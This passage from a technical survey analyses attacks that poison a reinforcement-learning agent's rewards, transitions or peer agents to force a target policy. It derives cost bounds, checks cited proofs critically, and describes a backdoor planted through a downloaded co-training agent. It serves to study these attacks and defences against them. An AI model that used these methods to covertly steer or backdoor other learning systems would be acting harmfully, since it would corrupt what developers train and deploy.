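½(1 − γ) · Δ · n^(1/p) ≤ minimum attack cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/p).

Here Δ is the largest amount by which another action's Q-value exceeds the target action's on the clean data, plus ε (or 0 if that sum is negative). T is the number of records, and n is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. The attacker can calculate Δ from the clean data before solving the attack problem. In the two-state example, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has 9, so Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. With four records and the Euclidean norm, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8, and the actual cost is 2. The upper bound grows in proportion to T for p = 1 and to √T for p = 2. For p = ∞ it doesn't grow with T, because a larger data set doesn't require larger changes to individual rewards.

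Ma and colleagues also attack a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states. The next state is a linear function of the current state s and action a, plus noise, and the controller minimises a quadratic loss. The optimal policy always has the form a = Ks + k, where K is a matrix and k a constant vector. The attacker's target policy must therefore be linear, and it must also be optimal for some quadratic loss that the victim could infer from data. Ma and colleagues guarantee this by choosing a loss function first and taking its optimal policy as the target.

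The attack is harder to compute in this setting because the victim estimates the loss by solving a constrained optimisation problem. Ma and colleagues move those constraints from the victim's problem to the attacker's. The resulting problem is convex, and any solution to it is a valid attack in the original problem, but the method may miss an attack that needs smaller changes.

They tested the approach in two grid worlds and on the simulated vehicle. In the first grid world, most steps carry a penalty of 1 and some cells carry a penalty of 10, so the agent's best route to the goal is a detour around the high-penalty cells. The attacker wants it to go straight through them. In the second, the agent would normally go to a nearby goal worth 1 instead of a distant one worth 2, and the attacker wants it to go to the distant one. The vehicle learns from 400 recorded time steps of random driving.

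| Experiment | Attack cost (p = 2) | Norm of the original rewards (p = 2) | Rewards changed when p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 10 of 400 |

All three attacks succeeded. The vehicle's controller learned from the poisoned data matched the target policy to every reported digit. Compared with the controller learned from clean data, K hardly changed but k did, so the vehicle responds to its position and speed as before but heads for a different point.

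Ma and colleagues call these costs small compared with the original rewards, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, because adding the same constant to every reward would change the norm of the original rewards without changing the victim's best policy or the cost of the attack. The number of records the attacker must change is more informative. With p = 1, the attacker can put the whole change where it has the most influence. In the first grid world, the attacker raises a single reward by 3.27, for the action "up" at the goal. The agent used to earn nothing after arriving, but now expects 3.27 at every later step, which makes it worth crossing the high-penalty cells to arrive sooner. The attack cost includes this increase only once because the reward appears once in the data, although the victim plans to collect it repeatedly.

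### Changing the transitions

Some attackers can influence what happens after an action but not the reward for it. Their problem is harder because the transitions determine the occupancy measures. Both are now unknown, and the equations that link them contain products of the two:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′, π(s′), s) · μ(s′),

where d₀ is the distribution over starting states. Because of these products, the problem is not convex in general, and a solver may settle on an attack that is only locally the cheapest.

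An attack that changes only the transitions may also be impossible. If every reward is the same, all policies have the same return whatever the transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues note that the attack also fails if no two rewards differ by more than ε. The one-shot game has a single state, so there are no transitions to change. In the two-state example, an agent that always moves earns 0 at each step wherever it ends up, while staying earns 1, so no change to the transitions can make moving the better policy.

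Where an attack does exist, it can work by giving the wrong actions bad consequences. The attacker finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy and makes non-target actions lead there more often. Rakhsha and colleagues require each transition probability to remain at least δ times its original value, where δ is a small positive number. This keeps the environment ergodic. For victims that maximise average reward, they prove that the attack is feasible if the following holds for every non-target action that still needs to lose value:

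β(s, a) ≥ ε · (1 + D).

Here β(s, a) is roughly what the victim would lose by taking action a and landing in the worst state instead of following the target policy. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. A larger D makes the condition harder to meet because the neighbour may then visit s rarely, and a rare mistake has to be worse to lower the return by ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may exist even when the condition is not met.

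When the condition holds, the cost is at most 2 · ‖Λ‖ₚ, with

Λ(s, a) = (χ₀ + ε(1 + D)) / (χ₀ + β)

for actions that need to change and 0 for the rest, where χ₀ is χ(s, a) calculated with a margin of zero. Λ is the fraction of the way that the attacker moves the action's transitions towards the worst state, and the 2 appears because the norm counts probability both where the attacker removes it and where the attacker adds it. The corresponding lower bound is

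minimum attack cost · max |V| ≥ (δα/2) · max χ₀.

This bound has little practical value. With α = 0.1 and the value δ = 0.0001 that Rakhsha and colleagues use in their simulations, the right-hand side is 0.000005 · max χ₀.

An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions has to decide where to use which. Rakhsha and colleagues give a reward change the weight C_r and a change in transition probabilities the weight C_p. To make an action less attractive, the attacker can move an amount x of probability from a state s′ to the worst state. This lowers the action's Q-value by γ · x · (V(s′) − V_min), where V_min is the value of the worst state, at a cost of 2 · C_p · x. Lowering the reward by the same amount costs C_r times the reduction. Changing the transition is therefore cheaper when

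γ · C_r · (V(s′) − V_min) > 2 · C_p.

With the weights in their simulations, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, and γ = 0.99, this is true for any state worth at least 0.68 more than the worst one. Rakhsha and colleagues derive their upper bound on the joint cost from an attack that follows this rule: it redirects the most valuable transitions first and makes up the remaining difference with rewards. The lower bound is

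(1 − γ + γδα) / (2/C_r + γ · span(V)/C_p) · max χ₀,

where span(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest state values under the target policy. The wider this range, the more the attacker gains from redirecting a transition, and the lower the bound.

The joint problem is not convex either, but it becomes convex if the attacker does not change the rewards or transitions of any target action. The values of the target policy are then known in advance, and the remaining difficulty is μ(s), the neighbour's share of time in s. The argument is simplest for a victim that maximises average reward, where μ(s) is the reciprocal of the expected time between visits to s. After taking action a in s, the neighbour follows the target policy until it returns, and the expected return time from each next state is already known. Therefore 1/μ(s) is linear in the new transition probabilities, and so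 are the constraints. The problem also splits into |S|(|A| − 1) smaller ones that the attacker can solve separately.

For the unrestricted problem, Rakhsha and colleagues use an approximation. They generate many altered environments that already favour the target policy, solve the convex problem starting from each, and keep the result with the lowest cost. Any attack they find this way works, but it is not guaranteed to have the lowest possible cost.

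### What the simulated attacks cost

Both papers test the attacks on a chain of four states in which the agent can go left or right. The reward depends only on the state: 0.5 in two states, −0.5 in a third, and a value in the fourth that varies between −5 and 5 across experiments. The target policy always goes right. A second environment, modelled on a navigation task, has nine states and two actions per state. The attacker measures the size of an attack by its largest change (p = ∞) and requires margins between 0 and 1.

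Attacks that could change rewards succeeded at every margin ε, and their cost rose with ε. In the chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found no attack that changed only transitions for margins above 0.85 when the victim maximised average reward. In the journal version, with γ = 0.99, the limit was 0.75. The search was approximate, so an attack could still exist slightly above these limits.

Joint attacks often had a much lower cost than attacks on rewards or transitions alone. If the attacker solves both problems exactly, a joint attack can never have a higher cost than a reward-only attack, because it can leave the transitions unchanged. The main finding is therefore the size of the reduction, which depends on the weights C_r and C_p and would be smaller for an attacker who finds transitions harder to change. The joint attack had a much higher cost when it left the target actions untouched, as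 in the one-shot game.

The unrestricted problems also took much longer to solve. For longer versions of the chain, the average run times over five runs, in seconds, were:

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 126.97 |
| Both, target actions untouched | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Both, no restriction | 8.35 | 42.45 | 273.20 |

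Even the slowest attack took less than five minutes, so computation is not much of an obstacle at this scale. But an environment with 100 states is tiny compared with those used to train modern agents, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments for future work.

### Attacking a victim while it learns

An attacker who faces an online learner incurs a cost at every step where it intervenes. In Rakhsha and colleagues' method, the attacker first computes a poisoned environment in which the target policy is optimal, then draws the victim's rewards and next states from it. The attacker needs to know the original environment but not the victim's learning algorithm, because any learner with low regret will mostly follow the best policy for the feedback it receives.

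The offline attack with the lowest cost can be a poor choice when the victim learns online. If it changes the rewards or transitions of target actions, the attacker has to keep intervening after the victim has learned the target policy, because the victim keeps taking those actions. Suppose the victim plays the one-shot game 10,000 times and chooses a in 100 rounds and no-op, the target action, in the rest. Changing both rewards by 0.2 has a total cost of 2,000, while lowering only the reward for a, by 0.4, has a total cost of 40.

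An online attacker therefore leaves target actions untouched and intervenes only when the victim deviates. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accordingly call an environment attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Because the attacker can no longer raise the rewards for target actions, it has to lower the rewards for other actions enough. This may be impossible if rewards have a fixed range, and according to *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, changing rewards alone then cannot guarantee success.

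The victim's regret, which limits how often it deviates, also limits how much the attack costs. Let

K = (μ_max/ε) · (expected regret + 2 · max |V|),

which is the earlier bound on the share of off-target steps multiplied by T, and so a bound on their expected number. For a reward attack on a learner that maximises average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that

expected average cost ≤ max χ · K^(1/p) / T.

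For p = 1, the bound holds because the victim takes at most K off-target steps on average, and each adds at most max χ to the total cost. For an attack on transitions, 2 · max Λ replaces max χ. If regret grows with the square root of T, so does the bound on the total cost, and the bound on the average cost falls by a factor of ten when training lasts a hundred times as long. Attacking a victim that learns more efficiently therefore has a lower cost, because the victim spends less time on the actions the attacker has to penalise.

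In the one-shot game, a wider margin requires a larger change to the reward for a, but it also increases the regret from each of the victim's mistakes, so a learner with a given total regret can make fewer of them. The total cost is at most (0.3 + ε)/ε times the regret, which is 4 times the regret at ε = 0.1 and 2 times at ε = 0.3. An online attacker may therefore prefer a wider margin than an offline attacker would, as long as it does not increase the victim's total regret.

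These bounds describe long training runs. UCRL, the algorithm that Rakhsha and colleagues use as one of their victims, has regret of at most

34 · D′ · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(T/q))

with probability 1 − q, where D′ measures how long it takes to travel between the most distant states. With four states, two actions, q = 0.05 and the most favourable case of D′ = 1, this limit exceeds T until about 600,000 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T anyway, so the formula guarantees nothing for shorter runs.

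In simulations, the attacks worked without any such guarantee. Rakhsha and colleagues set the margin to 0.1 and averaged results over 20 runs in each of the two environments. When the attack spared target actions, the victim followed the target policy and the average cost was low. Otherwise, the total cost grew in proportion to time, as in the one-shot calculation above. The share of off-target steps and the average cost kept falling when the victim used UCRL, but levelled off when it used Q-learning, which estimates Q-values directly from experience. The Q-learning victim took a random action with a fixed probability of 0.001, so it never stopped deviating, and the attacker had to respond each time.

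Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that two learning algorithms are too few to tell which kinds of learner are most vulnerable. They also leave open the case where the attacker does not know the environment. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) studies such an attacker, who sits between the environment and the victim and alters the rewards and next states that the victim observes.

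## When is a target policy out of reach of bounded reward changes?

An attacker who can set rewards to any value can make any policy optimal, at least in an ergodic environment. Real reward signals usually have limits, though. A star rating runs from one to five, and a click either happens or doesn't, so the attacker can't log a reward of −40 for an unwanted action. These limits put some target policies out of reach, and in simple environments one can calculate which ones.

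### A cap on each change

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. The victim uses Q-learning, and the attacker sees the victim's Q-values at every step and can react to them.

Adding Δ to every reward for ever raises every Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run no attack can raise a Q-value by more than that, or lower it by more. The attacker can therefore shift the difference between two actions by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Let G be the largest lead that the optimal action has over the target action in any state, measured in clean Q-values. The attack must fail if

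Δ < (1 − γ)/2 · G,

because in at least one state the target action then never catches up. The attack can succeed if

Δ > (1 + γ)/2 · G.

To prove the second result, Zhang and colleagues raise the Q-value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. They then work backwards from these Q-values to rewards, as Ma and colleagues did. Each reward equals the Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ) · Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ.

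The upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, or 19 times at γ = 0.9, and neither result covers the caps in between. In the two-state example, staying is worth 1 more than moving, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. For an attacker who makes one fixed change to the rewards, the limit is 0.5, because the reward for staying has to fall from 1 to below 0.5 while the reward for moving rises from 0 to above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to push against the left-hand wall whenever it is there. The thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132, and attacks worked with a cap of 0.1, which is below the upper threshold.

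A looser cap also makes the attack faster. With a cap of 0.2, a fixed change to the rewards left the victim off target for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With a cap of 1, an attack that reacted to the victim's Q-values left it off target for only about 30. Reacting to the Q-values gave no advantage at a cap of 0.1.

### A fixed range for rewards

Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the victim departs from the target policy on only finitely many steps. They don't count how much reward the attacker changes in total, and their attacker may keep changing the rewards for target actions indefinitely. An attacker who wants the total to grow more slowly than the number of training steps has to leave those rewards unchanged. In *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues combine this restriction with a requirement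 that every reward the victim sees lie between 0 and 1.

Their counterexample has the same layout as the two-state example, but each episode lasts only two steps and there is no discounting. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving earns 1 in either state. The target policy is to stay everywhere, and the attacker may not change the rewards for these target actions. Starting from A, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A victim that first moves to B and then stays there earns the reward for moving, which the attacker can lower only to 0, plus 0.6 for staying. This total is at least 0.6, so the attacker cannot make the target policy optimal.

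Whether a target policy is out of reach depends on how the attacker is restricted. If the attacker raises the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to just over 0.3 and sets the reward for moving to 0, staying becomes the best policy. But the attacker must then change rewards by a total of about 0.1 in every episode that starts in A, or about 1,000 over 10,000 such episodes, and this total keeps growing as training continues. Here, a policy is out of reach if achieving it requires a total change proportional to the length of training, which an attacker facing a short training run might accept.

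Rangi and colleagues consider an attacker who can also replace the victim's actions before they take effect. In the counterexample, replacing "move" with "stay" gives the victim 0.5 whatever it chooses, so the target policy only ties with the alternatives. An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always succeed if the target actions have positive average rewards. Whenever the victim deviates, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Deviating at the first step of the counterexample is then worth 0 + 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target policy. The total amount of manipulation grows roughly as √T over T episodes, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the environment.

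### Rewards that cannot change independently

So far the attacker has been able to change the reward for one action without affecting any other. This is harder when the victim generalises. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that some attacks on linear bandits are impossible, and that the geometry of the arms determines which. In a linear bandit, each arm has a feature vector, and its expected reward is the inner product of that vector with a parameter vector θ shared by all arms. Suppose three arms have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third arm's expected reward is always the average of the other two, so no θ makes it better than both.

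Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this analysis to environments with states. In a linear MDP, every state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) with d components and a length of at most 1. Rewards and transitions at each step h are linear in it:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h,

P_h(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) · p_hi(s′),

where each p_hi is a probability distribution over next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the parameter vector θ_h has a length of at most √d, and an episode lasts H steps. The Q-values are then linear in the features too. An ordinary MDP with a short list of states and actions is the special case in which every pair has a feature of its own.

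The attacker looks for poisoned parameters θ′₁, …, θ′_H that give the target policy the largest possible margin. The programme is to maximise ε subject to

1. Q′_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′_h(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,
3. ‖θ′_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first two constraints apply at every step h to the states that the target policy π† can visit at that step. Q′ is the target policy's Q-values under the poisoned rewards. The first constraint is the margin. The second keeps the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the victim behaves as intended. The third keeps the poisoned parameters within the size that the definition of a linear MDP allows. Because the transitions are fixed, Q′ is linear in θ′ and finding the maximum, ε*, is a convex problem, as in the earlier reward attacks.

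Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim that an environment is attackable, in the sense introduced earlier, exactly when ε* is positive. In that case, an attack whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes T must exist against every no-regret learner, meaning one whose total regret also grows more slowly than T.

The reported ε* for the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues is −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. That value depends on two conditions that the printed programme does not impose. The first is that poisoned rewards stay between 0 and 1. The third constraint alone would allow a reward of −1 for moving, and a margin of 0.9. The second is that some episodes start in B. If all of them start in A, the target policy never visits B, so the attacker may also lower the reward for staying there, and the margin is 0.25.

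Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that replacing the third constraint with a cap Δ on each change reproduces the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues, so that ε* is positive exactly when Δ exceeds that threshold. In the two-state example the threshold is 0.95. But if the rewards for moving must stay at 0, the attacker has to lower the reward for staying below 0, which takes a cap above 1. If the rewards for moving may change, a cap above 0.5 is enough.

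### Why the sign of the margin should decide

If ε* is positive, the attacker computes θ′ and reports the reward given by θ′ whenever the victim deviates from the target policy. The second constraint ensures that the unaltered rewards for target actions also agree with θ′, so the victim in effect learns in a single, consistent environment where the target policy is best. As with the online attacks described earlier, the victim's regret then limits how often it deviates, which keeps the total cost sublinear.

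This argument can fail when a deviation leads to a state that the target policy never visits. Q′ measures the value of deviating once and then returning to the target policy, but the victim may have a better action in the new state, and no constraint covers it. For example, suppose the target policy earns 0 and then 0.5, while a deviation earns 0 and leads to a state with two actions whose rewards, because of the features, always add up to 1. The attacker can lower the reward for the action that the target policy prescribes there to 0, so the deviation's Q′ is 0 and the target policy appears better by a margin of 0.5. But the other action now earns 1, so the victim will deviate. With rewards between 0 and 1, no choice of parameters makes the target policy strictly best, because one of the two actions always earns at least 0.5. The claim holds if deviations never lead outside the states that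 the programme checks.

For the other direction, suppose ε* is negative. The definition requires an attack that works against every no-regret learner, so one counterexample is enough. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues choose LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Assume that an attack succeeded against it with total tampering that grew sublinearly in T. The victim would take the target actions a number of times proportional to T, so the average tampering per visit would shrink to zero and its estimates for those actions would approach their true values. Its estimates for other actions could still be wrong, but because it would keep choosing the target actions, no other action could have a higher estimate once the bonuses had faded. The victim's estimates would therefore satisfy the programme with a margin of at least 0, which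 contradicts a negative ε*.

This covers any attack on that learner, including one that changes its methods during training. In the boundary case ε* = 0, the proof covers only attacks that, like the programme's, keep the poisoned parameters fixed and leave the target actions untouched.

The proof also modifies the learner, LSVI-UCB. The standard version applies a constant amount of regularisation, a penalty that pulls the fitted parameters towards zero. The proof makes this penalty grow with the square root of the number of episodes, which weakens the guarantee on the victim's regret from about √T to about T^(3/4). The result therefore doesn't cover standard LSVI-UCB or Q-learning. An environment counts as "intrinsically robust" if at least one learner withstands attacks that use little manipulation, so another learner in the same environment may still be vulnerable to them.

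The stronger penalty is meant to satisfy the third constraint by keeping the victim's parameter vectors shorter than 1/(2|S|), where |S| is the number of states. This can't work in general, because features have length at most 1, so such short vectors can only represent Q-values up to 1/(2|S|). Yet in the same proof, the estimates converge to the true Q-values, which can be larger. In the two-state counterexample, the limit would be 0.25, but the target policy is worth 0.5 from A. The core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on this step, and a better proof may well exist, but the printed one leaves the impossibility result unproved for most environments.

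### An attacker who has to learn the environment

To solve the programme, the attacker needs the true rewards and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who knows only the features and learns the rest by watching the victim. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker steers the victim towards the target policy with rewards derived mainly from the geometry of the features. As the victim follows the target policy, the attacker observes the clean rewards along it and uses them to estimate how much to lower the reward of each alternative, with an allowance for error. After that, the attacker penalises only deviations from the target policy, apart from making a limited correction for the rewards it distorted in the first stage.

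Leaving out logarithms and factors that do not depend on the number of episodes, the total cost is at most of the order of

T₁ + √(T · T₁) + T/√T₁.

A short first stage leaves poor estimates, which increases the last term, while a long one increases the other two. Setting T₁ = √T balances them at T^(3/4). For 20,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is about 1,700 and √T is about 140. Rangi and colleagues achieve the √T rate for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, provided the attacker can also replace actions or rewards are unbounded.

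The theorem requires strong conditions. The victim must be an optimistic learner that builds a model of the environment, every action in a checked state must lead to another checked state (which closes the gap described above), and the data must be varied enough. Both stages must also succeed by a large enough margin. Most importantly, the theorem assumes a bound on the victim's regret after the switch between stages instead of deriving one, although much of what needs proving is whether the victim keeps to the target policy at that point. If either stage fails its check, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that this rules out only their own construction.

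### Testing the prediction

Few interesting tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find features in which a task looks approximately linear. They set a target behaviour for each of three standard control tasks: in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot should run backwards; in Mountain-Car, the car should climb the wrong hill; and in Pendulum, the agent should hold the pole out sideways instead of upright. They also used FrozenLake, a small grid game. For each task they collected 100 learned versions with a positive ε* ("vulnerable") and 100 without ("robust"), and attacked a victim in each for up to 20,000 episodes.

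They judged the outcome by whether the attacker's total reward changes grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps, and by whether the victim ended up showing the target behaviour. The table gives the share of versions in which the result matched the prediction.

| Task | Vulnerable: spending slows | Vulnerable: target behaviour appears | Robust: spending does not slow | Robust: target behaviour does not appear |
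|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The left half of the table is more convincing than the right. When the programme finds a margin, the attack built on it nearly always works, even though the tasks are only roughly linear. The right half shows that, as expected, such an attack tends to fail when the programme finds no margin, but this is only weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The target behaviour still appeared in 7–12% of the robust versions.

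The behavioural tests also don't require the agent to follow a target policy. The Half-Cheetah test requires only that the agent's average speed be negative. The FrozenLake test requires only that the agent fail to reach its original goal, so any incompetent agent would pass it. In separate plots, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measure how close the victim comes to the target policy by the distance between the two neural networks' weights. But networks with very different weights can behave identically, for example if one is a copy of the other with its hidden units reordered, so a large distance does not prove that the attack failed.

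The labels are even harder to interpret, because the vulnerable and robust versions came from the same Half-Cheetah task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtained them by stopping the feature training early and tuning its settings by hand until they had enough of each. A label therefore describes one learned representation and does not establish whether Half-Cheetah itself is robust. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task, although they conclude that the programme accurately predicts attack success there.

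The paper's sensitivity test suggests that a label can be fragile. The test generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions and added noise to the parameters before solving the programme. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign of ε*. Noise in the rewards rarely changed it when ε* was further than 0.1 from zero, but closer to zero the sign stayed the same in only 73% of cases at a noise level of 0.1 and 60% at 0.2. Even slight noise in the features often reversed the sign, and in the control tasks the neural network has to estimate the features.

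## What changes when the attacker controls only another agent?

When rewards depend on shared features, an attacker can't change the reward for one action without affecting the rewards for others. An attacker who controls only a peer of the victim faces a similar restriction, even if nothing caps the rewards. In this attack, which Mohammadi and colleagues call implicit poisoning, the attacker leaves the environment unchanged and alters the peer's policy. This changes the victim's rewards and state transitions.

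### The effective environment

Let a₁ be the peer's action and a₂ the victim's. For any fixed peer policy π₁, the victim faces an ordinary single-agent environment whose rewards and transitions are averages over the peer's actions:

R̄(s, a₂) = Σ π₁(s, a₁) · R₂(s, a₁, a₂),

P̄(s, a₂, s′) = Σ π₁(s, a₁) · P(s, a₁, a₂, s′),

where both sums run over a₁ and R₂ is the victim's reward. This is the victim's effective environment. The victim learns in it just as it would in any other MDP and need not know that a second agent exists.

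The attacker can only produce environments that some peer policy induces. In the one-shot game, the effective rewards for a, b and no-op are q, 1 − q and r. An attacker who poisons rewards directly can set these three numbers independently, but one who controls the peer can't change r and can lower the reward for a only by raising the reward for b by the same amount. In an environment with nine states and two actions per agent, a reward attacker chooses 18 numbers, while a peer attacker chooses nine probabilities, each of which may affect both rewards and transitions.

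Part of the restriction arises because the two agents move simultaneously, so the peer's mixture of actions in a state can't depend on the victim's action there. If the peer could see the victim's move first, it could always pick whichever of a and b the victim had not chosen. The victim would then earn 0 from either action and r from no-op, and an attack would exist whenever r ≥ ε. With simultaneous moves, an attack exists only when r ≥ 0.5 + ε.

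### Finished victims and learning victims

Researchers first studied attacks through another agent at test time. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to beat simulated robots whose training was over. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial one won 86% by lying on the ground in positions that led the runner's policy to choose bad actions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

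In this attack, Gleave and colleagues hold the victim's policy fixed, so the attacker faces a single-agent environment and can solve it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In implicit poisoning, the victim solves a single-agent environment that the attacker chooses, which makes the attacker's problem bi-level.

A good test-time attack can be a bad training-time attack. In the one-shot game, a victim that has finished training against the default policy always plays a. A test-time attacker makes the peer play b, and the victim earns 0. If the victim were still learning, it would switch to b and earn 1. Gleave and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained their victims further against an adversary. The victims became resistant to that adversary, although repeating the attack produced a new one that beat them. Their attack exploits mistakes that the victim makes in unfamiliar situations,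 whereas implicit poisoning relies on the victim learning well. They justify assuming a fixed victim by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

The attacker's goal also differs. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) sets out two objectives in which an adversary minimises the victim's return, one with a fixed victim and one with a victim that keeps learning. Neither includes a target policy, so letting the victim learn does not by itself make a test-time attack targeted. The attacker in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has even less access at test time and may only add third-party agents that take no direct part in the victim's task.

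A more recent attack uses another agent during training to plant a backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) considers developers who train their agent alongside one downloaded from a third party. The attacker supplies the downloaded agent and has no other access. The attack was tested in three Atari games and was active in a small part of training. The trigger later produced the hidden behaviour in 31% to 91% of trials, depending on the game, learning algorithm and network. Further training against normal opponents was a weak defence, lowering the rate from 83.2% to 69.5% in one test.

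These experiments support the idea that controlling a peer is enough to influence what a victim learns, but they don't test the theory of implicit poisoning. Mohammadi and colleagues study stationary peers, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, while the peer in Liu and colleagues' attack keeps track of earlier events and switches between behaviours. A peer that remembers what the victim did can respond later, so the limits on stationary peers described below may not apply.

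### Why the constraints are no longer linear

With two agents, the victim's return is

ρ = Σ μ(s) · π₁(s, a₁) · π₂(s, a₂) · R₂(s, a₁, a₂),

where π₂ is the victim's policy and the sum runs over all states and both agents' actions. A reward attacker changes only R₂, so the return is linear in the attacker's choice. Here the attacker's choice enters twice: directly through π₁, and indirectly through the occupancy measure μ, because the peer's actions can affect which states the victim visits. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns, as they do for an attacker who poisons transitions.

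Suppose, for example, that the victim's target action leads to a junction where the peer chooses one of two corridors. In each corridor, the peer also decides whether the victim receives 1 or 0. The victim's alternative action is worth 0.7, and discounting is negligible. The table compares two peer policies with the policy halfway between them.

| Peer policy | Probability of the first corridor | Average reward in the first corridor | Average reward in the second corridor | Value of the target action |
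|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two policies make the target action better than the alternative by 0.3, but the third makes it worse by 0.2. In a convex problem, any point between two successful attacks would also succeed. Since that isn't true here, a search that improves the peer's policy step by step can get stuck even if a successful attack exists.

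### Which alternatives the attacker has to check

In an ergodic environment, the neighbour test for single-agent attacks also applies here, with all returns calculated under the peer policy π₁. The test makes a given attack easy to check, but finding one is still hard because the inequalities are not linear in π₁.

If the target policy leaves some states unvisited, its ordinary neighbours are the wrong policies to check. A neighbour follows the target policy even in states it never reaches, but a real victim that reaches one can do whatever is best there. The programme of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues has the same gap.

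Mohammadi and colleagues close the gap by strengthening the neighbours. For each state s that the target policy visits and each non-target action a₂ in that state, they consider a policy that

- takes a₂ in s,
- follows the target policy in every other state that the target policy visits, and
- acts optimally in the states that the target policy does not visit, given its behaviour in the rest.

The attack provably succeeds exactly when the target policy beats each of these strengthened neighbours by ε. Each neighbour requires solving a small planning problem. A quicker test computes the behaviour in unvisited states only once, but it requires a wider margin and can reject attacks that work.

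The peer affects which states the target policy visits, so the list of inequalities can change abruptly as the attacker adjusts π₁. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the target policy's Q-value lead in state s can't exceed 2. If the target policy ever visits s, an ordinary neighbour must spend at least 5% of its time there for the lead in return to reach ε. This condition doesn't apply if the target policy never visits s, so an attack can succeed when the peer keeps the victim out of s entirely but fail when the peer lets the victim in even once in a thousand episodes.

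### Deciding whether an attack exists

An attacker with unlimited control over rewards can always force the target policy in an ergodic environment. But Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when the attacker controls only a peer, even deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard. They do this by converting any instance of the logic problem 3-SAT into an attack problem.

A 3-SAT instance has n variables, each of which can be true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three literals, where a literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. An assignment of truth values satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the three literals true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

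The corresponding environment works as follows:

1. From the start state, the agents move to one of m clause states, each with probability 1/m.
2. In a clause state, the peer selects one of the clause's three literals, and the agents move to the state for that literal.
3. In a literal state, the victim chooses between the target action and an alternative. One of them leads to a value state and the other ends the episode by leading to a final state with no further rewards.
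4. In a value state, the peer gives the victim either a high or a low reward, and the episode ends.

The literals x and ¬x have separate literal states but share one value state. The victim has a real choice only in the literal states, because in every other kind of state the alternative action carries an infinite penalty (a large finite one would also work). Let v be the average reward that the peer gives in the value state of x.

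| State | Target action | Alternative action | Target action is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Go to the value state and receive v | Receive γ now and end | v > 1 |
| ¬x | End with nothing | Go to the value state and receive v | v < 0 |

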